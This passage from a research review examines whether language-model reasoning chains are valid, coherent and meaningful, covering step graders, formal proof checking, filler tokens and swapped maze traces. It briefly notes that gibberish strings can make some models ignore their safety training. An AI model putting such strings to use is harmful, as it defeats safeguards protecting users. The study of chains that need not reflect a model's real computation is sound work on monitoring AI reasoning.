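Stephen and Jha also print a chain as an example of following a path. According to their commentary, the model identifies a population of local interneurons, links it to the cerebellum, and then links the cerebellum to the control of movement. The printed chain contains neither "interneurons" nor "cerebellum". In it, the model notes that the mice in the question have trouble with fine movements and eliminates the other three options one at a time. Stephen and Jha say that the chain follows the path implicitly, and acknowledge that alignment has yet to be studied systematically. Their commentary shows how easily a reader who knows the reference path can find it in a chain that reaches the right answer.

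### Whether deep reasoning needs explicit abstractions

These papers supply much of the support for Belova and colleagues' larger claim that language models reason deeply only in fields with rigorous abstractions, such as mathematics and programming. Belova and colleagues write that people form abstractions first and then generalise from them, whereas developers of large models expect abstractions to emerge as a by-product of scale. In their view, training on a field's texts gives a model the field's vocabulary and facts, but not the reusable parts from which to build new solutions. In geometry, those parts are already explicit. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, combines a learned model with a formal language in which a program can check each deduction. Belova and colleagues conclude that other fields should build comparable structures and generate training data from them.

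The strongest evidence that a chain follows the structure of its domain is a comparison in which three-hop tasks taught the model more than the same number of single facts. The neuroscience results also support this, since the untrained model's score fell by 4.8 points between three and five hops, while the fully trained model's fell by 2.7. All of this work comes from one research group at Princeton, which tested its models mainly on questions from its own graphs.

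The neuroscience paper also contains evidence against the word "only". Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on the textbook graph, scored 82.2% on the five-hop questions, and the Qwen3 model without that training scored 76.4%, where guessing would give 25%. General training was evidently enough to answer most of these questions, even in a field without a formal language. Belova and colleagues could answer that multiple-choice questions like the sarcoma example need less reasoning than their hop counts suggest, but this would weaken their own case equally, because they measured the gains from training on graphs with the same kind of question.

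Automatic checking could instead explain the success in mathematics and programming. In both fields a program can often check an answer, so developers can run reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on an enormous scale. Explicit abstractions and easy checking tend to occur together, and a formal language provides both, so it is difficult to tell which of them matters. The medical experiments come closest to separating them, since rewarding correct answers alone produced most of the gain from rewarding both answers and paths. However, the model had already learned from chains that followed the graph, and the correct answers also came from the graph, so these experiments do not settle the question.

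## Whether the steps of a chain cohere

A chain can include every concept on its reference path and still connect them badly. Path recall cannot detect this, so the coherence that the definition requires needs separate tests.

### Four properties under one word

Coherent steps bear on the conclusion, which can mean that each step contributes something, or that the steps together are enough to establish the answer. With validity and consistency, this makes four properties, and a chain can lack one while it has most of the others. Suppose that Maya buys three boxes of 12 pens, gives 10 pens to her school, and splits the rest equally with her brother. How many does she keep? A model writes:

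1. Each of the three boxes holds 12 pens.
2. Together they hold 36.
3. Giving 10 to the school leaves 26.
4. Two people share the 26 equally.
5. Each of them gets 13.

The table shows how a change to this chain can break each property.

| Property | Change | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: each step follows from what precedes it | Step 3 becomes "Giving 10 to the school leaves 28", and the last two steps continue with 28 and 14 | The subtraction is wrong, although the later steps follow from it |
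| Consistency: no step contradicts another | Step 4 becomes "Two people share all 36 equally" | Step 3 left only 26 to share |
| Relevance: each step helps | Step 1 becomes "Twelve pens fit in three rows of four" | This is true, but no later step uses it |
| Sufficiency: the steps together establish the answer | Step 5 becomes "Since 26 is even, each gets a whole number of pens" | This is true, but it doesn't say which number |

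If the premises are consistent and every step is strictly valid, no two steps can contradict each other, so a contradiction means that the premises are inconsistent or a step is invalid. Checking for contradictions is still useful, because a checker can find one without knowing which of the two steps is wrong.

Validity and sufficiency also depend on how large a step we allow. The answer "13" follows logically from the facts about the pens, even with no chain in between. Any useful standard therefore has to limit how large a step can be.

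### Parsing a chain into a formal proof

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, set this limit exactly. They built a dataset, PrOntoQA, from small random ontologies, which are hierarchies of concepts with properties. A program derives a proof from each ontology by one rule, modus ponens:

$$\frac{\forall x\,\big(f(x) \rightarrow g(x)\big) \qquad f(a)}{g(a)}$$

If every *f* is a *g*, and *a* is an *f*, then *a* is a *g*. A simple grammar then turns the ontology and the proof into English. The facts given in one question include that Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, and carnivores are not herbivorous. The model has to classify "Fae is not herbivorous" as true or false.

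Because the grammar is so simple, a parser can run it in reverse. It converts each sentence of the model's chain into a logical formula, and a program then tries to prove that formula from the earlier ones. Each step receives a label on three scales:

- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if modus ponens is enough to prove it. It is broadly valid if it needs a further rule, as when a model combines "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals" into "cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
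- **Atomicity.** An atomic step needs only one application of the rule. Going from "Fae is a cat" directly to "Fae is a mammal" skips a step.
- **Utility.** A step is misleading if it starts from the correct proof but its conclusion is not part of that proof. "Fae is a mammal" follows from "Fae is a carnivore", but it does nothing to settle whether Fae is herbivorous.

The best model in the study was a 2022 version of InstructGPT. On five-hop questions about invented concepts such as "wumpus", about 93% of its steps were strictly valid and about 6% were invalid. But its accuracy on these questions fell to chance when the prompt listed the facts in the reverse of their order in the proof. In failed proofs, the first departure from the correct proof was far more often a misleading step than an invalid one.

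A likely reason is that the model can write a valid step by matching one fact with one rule, without using the question. Choosing the useful rule at a fork is harder because it depends on where each branch leads several steps later. The worked examples in the prompt contained only correct proofs, so they gave the model no practice at this choice. But Saparov and He also tried examples that showed a search backing out of dead ends, and the same pattern appeared. The longer a chain stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

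These scores are out of date because they come from before developers trained models to write long chains. The weakness also isn't inherent to transformers, since the small model that Ye and colleagues trained on arithmetic problems had identified the quantities it needed before it began to write. The method is still useful, as it shows that a chain can be valid at every step and still fail to reach the answer.

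### Scoring chains written in ordinary prose

Most chains don't come from a grammar that a parser can reverse. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, use a model trained for natural language inference instead, which estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. One of their 18 scores takes the steps *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and looks for the worst contradiction between any two:

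$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \max_{j<i}\; p_{\text{contr}}(h_i, h_j)$$

Here *p*<sub>contr</sub> is the estimated probability that two steps contradict each other. If it is 0.95 for "leaves 26" and "share all 36", and lower for every other pair, the chain scores 0.05. This calculation needs neither the correct answer nor a reference chain. But the ROSCOE scores for missing and redundant steps do compare the chain with a reference chain, so a sound chain that solves the problem differently can score lower.

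Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *ReCEval*, measure relevance without a reference chain. They ask how much easier a step makes it to predict the answer:

$$\text{gain}_i = \log g(\hat a \mid s_1, \dots, s_i) - \log g'(\hat a \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

The inputs are the steps *s* and the answer *â* that the chain reached. *g* and *g*′ are the probabilities that two separately trained models give to that answer, with and without the step respectively. If a step raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its gain is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. The remark about three rows of four would leave the probability about the same, so its gain would be near zero. Since *â* may be wrong, a step that strongly supports a wrong answer also has a high gain, and ReCEval relies on separate scores for validity and consistency to detect it. The chain's value on each score is that of its worst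 step.

Prasad and colleagues measured how well their scores correlated with known errors and with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When a program had inserted invented facts into good chains, the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best earlier score. The correlation with human ratings of the overall quality of model-written chains was only 0.36 on school arithmetic and 0.22 on questions about a passage. Such automatic metrics were evidently much better at finding planted errors than at judging natural ones.

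A process reward model learns to grade steps from labelled examples. For Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, people labelled 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and stopped at the first error in each solution. The trained grader reads a problem and a solution, and gives a probability *p*ᵢ that step *i* is correct. The score of a chain with *L* steps is the product:

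$$\text{score} = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_i$$

If the five steps about the pens receive 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.98, the chain scores 0.91. If the third receives 0.20 instead, the chain scores 0.19. The product also falls as the chain gets longer. A chain of fifty steps at 0.99 each scores 0.61, while a five-step chain with one doubtful step at 0.65 and the rest at 0.99 scores 0.62.

Human labels are expensive, so some developers label a step automatically by how often solutions that continue from it reach the right answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Hard2Verify* that this measures whether a step could lead to a correct answer, not whether it is correct. If a model often recovers from its mistakes, this method would label those mistakes as good steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a comparison in which a grader trained on machine-made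 labels was very poor at locating errors.

### Separating real dependence from a judge's bias

Many researchers now simply ask a general language model to judge the chain. Such judges tend to approve of text like their own, and can see a logical connection where the words merely often occur together. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *FACT-E*, try to cancel these biases by comparison. They cut the chain after step *i* and have a model write a second continuation from the same opening, with a deliberate error such as an omitted step or a wrong operation. The judge then picks the better continuation. With *L* steps and a set *E* of error types, the first part of the score is the share of comparisons that the original wins:

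$$F = \frac{1}{|E|\,(L-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{L-1} \sum_{e \in E} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{original preferred at cut } i \text{ under error } e\big]$$

The second part, *C*, comes from asking the judge several times whether the chain is enough to reach the correct answer. *C* is the average of the judge's probabilities of "yes", with each "no" answer counted as zero. The final score is *R* = *F* × *C*.

The five steps about the pens can be cut in four places. With two types of error, the judge makes eight comparisons, and if it prefers the original in seven, *F* is 0.875. If it answers "yes" with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 and then answers "no", *C* is 0.57 and the chain scores about 0.50.

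One printed example involves a right triangle in which angle *E* is the right angle, *EF* = 7 and sin *D* = 0.7. A chain that correctly finds *DE* = √51 scores 0.998. Another chain mistakes *DE* for the hypotenuse, answers 10, and scores 0. In a different example, the problem is to raise 1 to an enormous power. A chain that gets the right answer but also includes the fact that any number to the power of 0 is 1 scores 0.596.

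A model wrote both continuations from the same opening, so a judge's preference for model-written text should affect them about equally. But the damaged continuation in the printed example is also shorter, so a judge that favors thorough answers could prefer the original for that reason. A flawed continuation can also win only because the alternative is worse.

Sun and colleagues call *F* "faithfulness", but it measures how well a judge thinks the written steps support each other, not what produced the model's answer. Their main evidence is that choosing chains by the full version of the score gave the best or second-best answer accuracy in 8 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, sometimes by a fraction of a point. This supports using the score to pick answers, but it doesn't show how often the score finds a bad step.

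### How often graders miss a bad step

To measure that, researchers need chains in which people have marked the errors. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems and had experts mark the first wrong step in each. Pandit and colleagues then built a harder test from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps.

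Both groups report the harmonic mean of two rates, which Pandit and colleagues call balanced F1. For single steps, the rates are the share of correct steps that a grader accepts and the share of wrong steps that it rejects. The harmonic mean is low if either rate is low. A grader that accepts 98% of correct steps but rejects only 10% of wrong ones would score 18, although the ordinary average is 54.

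| Grader | Judging every step | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

These are the balanced F1 scores of 5 of the 29 graders that Pandit and colleagues tested. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on these harder proofs. Even GPT-5, the best grader, misjudged about one step in seven when correct and wrong steps are weighted equally. Weak graders failed mainly by accepting nearly everything.

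The errors the graders accepted are often gaps in an argument that otherwise looks competent. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that two expressions were equal for every input but proved it for only one. A fairly strong open grader passed the step without comment, but the human experts rejected it.

Graders also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct steps. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a grader over-critical when it does this in a fully correct solution, and tries to control strictness by adjusting the grader's internal activations. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) instead rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. The graders in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models probably do better.

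Human labels are not perfect either. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because no three out of up to five experts agreed on the first error. The remaining solutions are presumably clearer, so graders may do worse on an unfiltered set.

### What a proof checker guarantees

In formal mathematics, a program can replace the fallible judge. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small core program can check every inference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) groups Lean with the tests programmers run on code, because both execute the response instead of comparing it with a known answer.

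If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and any stated assumptions. The steps are therefore valid and sufficient, and they are consistent as long as the axioms and assumptions are. They may not all be relevant, because Lean also accepts proofs with correct intermediate results that nothing later uses.

The guarantee covers only the formal statement. Suppose a problem concerns a number between 3 and 5, and a model reverses the inequality signs in translation, so that the number must be less than 3 and greater than 5. No such number exists, so any conclusion follows from the assumption, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Someone who understands both the original problem and the formal statement has to check that they mean the same thing.

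Translation errors are common in the related practice of having a language model restate a puzzle for a logic solver. The solver reliably solves the problem it receives, but if the translation is wrong, the answer to the original puzzle can be wrong too. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, found that accuracy varied by up to 53 percentage points depending on the formal language and the guidance in the prompt.

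An accepted proof also doesn't show how the model found the answer. A model might recall the result from its training data and then submit hundreds of proofs until one passes. That proof would be sound, but the definition's unstated claim that the answer came from the steps would be false.

### What happened when people graded whole proofs

Final-answer scores overstated the mathematical ability of language models in early 2025. The leading models matched top human contestants in competitions that ask only for a number. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade complete proofs from 11 reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%.

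That result did not last long. Pandit and colleagues note that systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where human experts judged whether each step was correct and sufficiently supported. For the 2026 USA olympiad, LLM Stats' *USAMO 2026* lists a score of 36 out of 42, or 86%, for MiniMax M3. But two language models graded those proofs and the lower score counted, so this score is not directly comparable with the human grades from 2025. Using the lower score can reduce the effect of one lenient judge, but it does not help when both judges miss the same error.

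AI systems' proofs still have gaps on harder problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a test in which paid experts met at Harvard for two days to review proofs by AI systems. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, as a journal does when it accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were partly a matter of judgment.

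All these grades are for finished proofs, which may be much tidier than the chains that produced them. Pandit and colleagues, for instance, instructed the models to write in the style of an exam answer. A reasoning model can spend thousands of tokens on false starts and then present a clean argument. The improvement since 2025 therefore shows that models can produce coherent proofs, but it is weaker evidence that their chains are coherent.

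### Right answers after incoherent chains

ProcessBench provides more direct evidence about chains, because the models that wrote its solutions worked through each problem in the answer itself. Zheng and colleagues counted how many solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step.

| Source of the problems | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 3.5% |
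| MATH (competition problems) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The study tested open models from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages don't describe current systems. In every model, though, right answers followed faulty chains more often as the problems got harder.

A model can give a correct answer after a flawed chain in several ways. The error may be in a step that the answer doesn't need. Two errors may cancel, as when a model writes 36 − 10 = 28 and then 28 ÷ 2 = 13. An invalid method can happen to work, like simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out both sixes. The model may also have reached the answer without the chain, from memory or through unwritten computation. A reader can recognise the first three cases in the text, but not the last.

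Some definitions of a correct step imply that a solution with any incorrect step must have a wrong answer. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) gives one such definition, noting that earlier work had no formal one. The definition is convenient for proving theorems about graders, but it conflicts with the experts' labels, which mark an incorrect step in more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions with correct answers.

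### Abandoned attempts and backtracking

Current reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and start again. Suppose the chain about the pens reads "Giving 10 to the school leaves 28. No, it leaves 26", and then continues correctly to 13. Most people would accept this chain. But a score set by the worst contradiction would be close to zero, a product of step probabilities would be low, and a grader looking for the first error would stop at 28. Proof by contradiction causes a similar problem, because it starts from a false assumption in order to refute it.

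Even when a chain never corrects an error, it is unclear how to grade the steps that follow. If a model computes *x* = 2 when *x* is really 3, the later algebra may be valid and still give false results. ProcessBench records only the first error, so it doesn't need to grade later steps. Hard2Verify marks every step that depends on the error as wrong, as an olympiad examiner might. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025) are more tolerant and allow a good step to correct an earlier mistake, or to explore a direction that turns out to be wrong, as long as the attempt was logical.

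In PrOntoQA, Saparov and He instead count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, whatever else the chain contains. Abandoned attempts therefore don't lower the score. But a chain with several invalid steps can also pass, so a good score does not mean that the whole chain is coherent.

For chains with backtracking, grading only the steps that support the answer and treating the rest as exploration seems the better compromise. In PrOntoQA a program can work out which steps the proof needs, but in ordinary prose a grader has to infer them from the wording, and the steps that support the answer in the written argument may not be the ones that influenced the model. To find out which steps did, researchers have to change them and see whether the answer changes.

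## Whether the intermediate tokens need to mean anything

The definition assumes that a chain helps because of its content. A simpler explanation is that every token a model writes gives it another round of computation before it has to answer, whatever the token is. If models improve just as much when their chains are meaningless or false, the content can't explain the improvement and is the wrong basis for judging a model's reasoning. Researchers have tested this with chains made of dots, chains from other problems, and chains full of wrong numbers.

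### Computation across a row of dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, replaced the whole chain with dots. In their main task, 3SUM, the model receives a list of short tuples of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero modulo 10 in every position. In one example, the inputs are A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The first digits of B, C and D add up to 10, and so do the second digits. Since 10 is 0 modulo 10, the answer is "true".

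A chain can make the task easier by listing the sum of every pair: AB = 11, AC = 74, AD = 28, BC = 83, BD = 37 and CD = 90. The model then only has to check whether one input completes a pair, as B completes CD. The sums don't depend on each other, so a model could also compute them all at once without writing them down.

Dots give a transformer room to compute because it computes activations at every position in the text, including those that hold only a dot. These activations can differ even though the dots are identical. One layer can add a different pair of inputs at each dot, the next can check whether a third input completes the sum, and the final position can detect whether any of these checks succeeded.

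Pfau and colleagues trained a small four-layer model from scratch. With lists of six tuples, it could learn the task with or without dots. With lists of 12, it was always right with dots but right only 66% of the time without them, which is close to guessing. The version without dots had trained for five times as many steps. To check whether the model was using the dots, the researchers froze most of it and retrained only the last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when the layer had 60% of them.

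The model needed special training to learn to use the dots. Half of its examples contained dots, and the other half contained the written sums of pairs. A model that trained on dots alone did no better than one without them. Dots also failed to help in eight of nine runs when the written examples were serial, meaning that later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. Most human reasoning is serial, so Pfau and colleagues doubt that ordinary text would readily teach a model to use filler. They also cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler.

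Unlike a written chain, dots don't lift the limit set by a transformer's fixed depth. They are the same whatever the model has computed, so they can't carry a result from the last layer at one position back to the first layer at the next. A transformer with dots stays within TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Dots should not be enough for problems like tracking a ball under shuffled cups through a long series of swaps.

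Later models can use filler without the special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 with five worked examples in the prompt, each containing filler. On a task that combines two facts by addition, 50 dots raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and 50 counting tokens raised Kimi's from 27.3% to 35.6%. On a two-step question about letter positions, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. Filler before the question did not help, as expected, because the activations at a position can use only the text before it. The paper also cites reports of gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These gains are modest, but they show that large models can do some useful computation while processing meaningless tokens.

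### Search traces that a program can check

Dots are an extreme case, since no reader would mistake them for reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, studied chains that do look meaningful, in a setting where a program can check every step. The model receives a grid of 30 × 30 cells, some of them walls, and has to find a path from a start cell to a goal. Its chain is a record of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next and a closed list of cells it has finished with. It gives each cell *n* a score:

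$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here *g* is the number of steps from the start, and *h* is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A cell two steps from the start, and three columns and one row from the goal, scores 2 + 4 = 6. A\* always explores the open cell with the lowest score. The trace records each cell as it joins a list, so "create 4 7 c2 c4" would record that this cell, at column 4 and row 7, joined the open list. Once the goal joins the closed list, the algorithm can recover the path.

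The researchers' validator replays a trace on the actual maze. It rejects the trace if a step enters a wall, opens a cell that is not next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that was never open. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the model's answer.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and paths. One model learned from mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. On new mazes of this kind, it found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came after a valid trace. They conclude that a valid trace is not a reliable sign of a correct answer, since the 97.7% figure would otherwise be 100%.

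That conclusion is too strong for this model, because its traces and paths are closely connected. Across all five kinds of test maze, about 43% of its paths were correct and 42.6% of its traces were free of errors, and these were almost entirely the same responses. Part of this overlap follows from the definition of a valid trace, which has to lead to the path the model gives.

The connection between valid traces and correct paths was weaker on harder problems. In another experiment, a model trained on mazes with A\* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens was tested on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only 51.8% of its correct paths came after a valid trace.

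### Traces from the wrong maze

In the most surprising experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues changed the training data by giving each maze the trace of a different maze while keeping the correct path as the answer. A swapped trace has the right format and is a sound search of its own maze, but its walls, start and goal don't match the maze it is paired with. The table shows the percentage of correct paths. The last two columns are for models trained on grids with randomly scattered walls.

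| Test mazes | Wilson, answers only | Wilson, correct traces | Wilson, swapped traces | Random walls, correct traces | Random walls, swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (no loops) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 40.8 | 45.8 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 44.6 | 51.0 |
| Depth-first (no loops) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 | 95.4 |
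| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 | 89.1 |

The models that trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given. The Wilson version still matched the correct-trace model on mazes without loops, and both did far better than a model that trained on answers alone. The random-walls version beat its correct-trace counterpart on every kind of maze, including the kind it trained on, and did so again when the researchers repeated the training from different initial weights.

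Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not make the traces more meaningful. It raised the swapped Wilson model's accuracy on its own mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but all of its traces remained invalid. For the random-walls model with correct traces, accuracy on its own mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

A trace of the wrong maze may help simply by acting as filler. In the swapped data, the trace contains no information about the right path, so training doesn't reward the model for using its content. But the trace adds many positions between the maze and the answer, and the model can compute at those positions as it can at dots. Valmeekam and colleagues did not train a version with the same number of dots in place of the trace, so their results can't separate the benefit of extra positions from any benefit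 of the A\* format.

Experiments with swapped traces suggest that a trace needs to be consistent rather than correct. In a smaller training set of 50,000 mazes, mixing correct and swapped traces lowered accuracy, which recovered only as the share of swapped traces approached 100%. The model solved 64.7% of Wilson mazes when a quarter of the traces were swapped and 60.0% when three-quarters were.

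Correct traces may also be at a disadvantage because they are harder to write. A model that imitates A\* has to keep track of a long search, and it can fail to do so in an unfamiliar maze. A swapped model can write the same sort of trace for any maze. Malformed text was the first error in 35.8% of responses from the Wilson model with correct traces, compared with 10.1% from the swapped version.

These experiments show that a model can benefit from a chain without meaningful content, but they do not show that a model with correct traces ignores them. Two models can reach the same accuracy even if one follows the search in its trace and the other does computation that its text does not describe.

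### Unfamiliar data and larger models

Zhao and colleagues (2025) were similarly sceptical in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*. They trained small models from scratch to transform strings of letters step by step, then changed the task, problem length or prompt format. The chains worked on problems close to the training data and failed on problems further from it, though the models still wrote fluent steps. This fits the results on longer mazes, where accuracy and trace validity declined together.

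Such models may not be representative of large ones. A model trained only on mazes can learn the word "create" only from its place in traces, so if the traces are irrelevant, the word has no meaning for it to learn. A large model has already learned connections between words and facts from an enormous amount of text. It also has many more layers and may be able to solve a small synthetic problem without any chain.

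Valmeekam and colleagues address this objection in an appendix. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written as English sentences. The table gives the percentage of correct paths.

| Test mazes | Answers only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Kruskal | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Depth-first | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
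| Drunkard's walk | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |
| Random walls | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.7 |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because the swapped model did much better than Qwen3-8B had before fine-tuning. But the answers-only model made the same improvement without any traces. The swapped model did worse than the answers-only model on four of the five kinds of maze and half a point better on the fifth. The model trained on correct traces beat the swapped model on all five. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and note that Qwen's training data may have included mazes. Still, in the only pretrained model they tested on mazes, irrelevant traces had no clear benefit over answers alone, while correct traces sometimes helped a lot.

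### The case against calling tokens thoughts

The same group at Arizona State University uses the maze results in a broader argument against calling intermediate tokens "thoughts" or "reasoning". In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that the metaphor is harmful because it encourages people to treat a plausible chain as evidence for the answer and a long chain as a sign of effort.

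Kambhampati and colleagues also argue that the intermediate tokens resemble human thought because models learn from human writing, and so produce phrases that people use while working on a problem. Training that rewards only the final answer does not tie those phrases to any particular computation. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, wrote "aha" in the middle of a solution, which its developers presented as a moment of insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that when a person says "aha", their state of mind has changed, whereas the model's next pass differs from the previous one only because the text now contains one more token.

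This shows that "aha" need not mark an insight, but it doesn't rule one out. The pass that produced the word had processed all the earlier text, and may have detected that an approach had failed. Once the word is in the text, it can make later passes more likely to begin a new attempt. That is compatible with Levy and colleagues' view that the chain stores the state of a computation. Only an experiment can show whether a given "aha" works this way.

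Their argument about length has more direct support. They took a model trained on mazes and gave it 100 trivial grids, with the start and goal in open space. It solved five of them and often kept writing until it reached its length limit. A\* would need very little search on such grids, so the long traces reflected how unfamiliar the problem was, not how difficult.

Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their group's studies of human readers. In one, smaller models were trained on chains from different sources. R1's long, meandering chains gave the best accuracy, but people rated them lowest for interpretability. In another, participants who saw a chain or its summary became more likely to accept wrong answers. The second result matters most for the definition, because anyone who judges whether a chain is coherent by reading it is exposed to the same effect.

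As an alternative, they propose to think of a chain as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, a useful addition *A* is any text that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid T + A) > P(\text{correct} \mid T)$$

This condition doesn't require *A* to make sense to a person. Text can strongly affect a model without meaning anything to its readers. For example, strings of gibberish can make some models ignore their safety training. But *A* can also be meaningful, since a correct intermediate result also makes the right answer more likely.

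Kambhampati and colleagues take a narrower position than their title suggests. They accept that some passages may be interpretable as reasoning, and argue only that users can't rely on this. They do not object to research on how the tokens help the model. They recommend checking the answer itself when people need to trust it. That is good advice for a maze or a proof, but it helps less with a medical diagnosis that nobody can check at the time.

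### False numbers and shuffled steps

Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence includes an experiment in which a model learned well from chains with many wrong numbers. The experiment also found that the order of the steps mattered a great deal. In it, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 chains that another model had written for mathematics problems, then repeated the training with altered versions of the chains. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

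| Chains used for fine-tuning | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Chains that reach wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Correct, without words such as "wait" and "but" | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5 |
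| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. The evidence on structure is fairly strong. Shuffling the steps removed all the benefit of fine-tuning, and inserting or deleting steps left the model worse than before. Removing signal words such as "wait" lowered performance by only 3.3 points, so the structure that mattered evidently did not consist of these words.

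The claim about content is too strong, because accuracy falls to 2.7% when every digit is replaced at random. If a program replaces only 70% of the digits, 30% stay as they were and another 7% are replaced with the same digit by chance. The correct digit therefore appears in 37% of cases and each wrong digit in only 7%, so a model can still learn that the correct digit is the most likely one, especially if it can already do arithmetic. When every digit is random, all digits are equally likely, and the model probably learned to write random numbers, including in its answers.

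A better reading is that a pretrained model tolerates many errors in its training examples as long as the truth remains the most common pattern. Li and colleagues varied the model's training examples and scored its final answers, so the model may have learned from chains with false numbers and then written true ones on the test problems.

The difference between training from scratch and fine-tuning helps to reconcile these results with the maze results. A model trained from scratch has to learn both the subject and how to use the chain from the same examples. If the chains are irrelevant to the problems, it can learn to treat them as filler. Li and colleagues' model could already do a good deal of mathematics, and a few thousand examples mostly taught it how to organise a long attempt, including how to check a result and back out of a dead end. Wrong numbers in the examples interfere little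 with learning this, but shuffled steps prevent it.

The two kinds of alteration also damage different things. Swapping a maze trace breaks its connection to the problem but keeps its internal order, whereas shuffling a mathematics chain disrupts only its order. No single experiment here compared both alterations on the same task and model, so the results don't establish a general rule that order matters and truth does not.

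### A learned vocabulary without words

If a chain doesn't have to consist of words, developers could replace it with something shorter. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which adds 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary. The tokens have names such as TOKEN_A and TOKEN_B and no initial meaning. The model writes a sequence of up to 128 of them before it answers.

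Training has to give the abstract tokens a use. In the first phase, the model sees a question, a chain in words, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can draw on the worded chain, but the researchers block the answer from doing so, so any help the chain gives the answer must pass through the activations at the abstract tokens. In the second phase, the researchers remove the worded chain, and the model learns to write abstract tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning rewards the sequences that lead to good responses, as judged by another language model.

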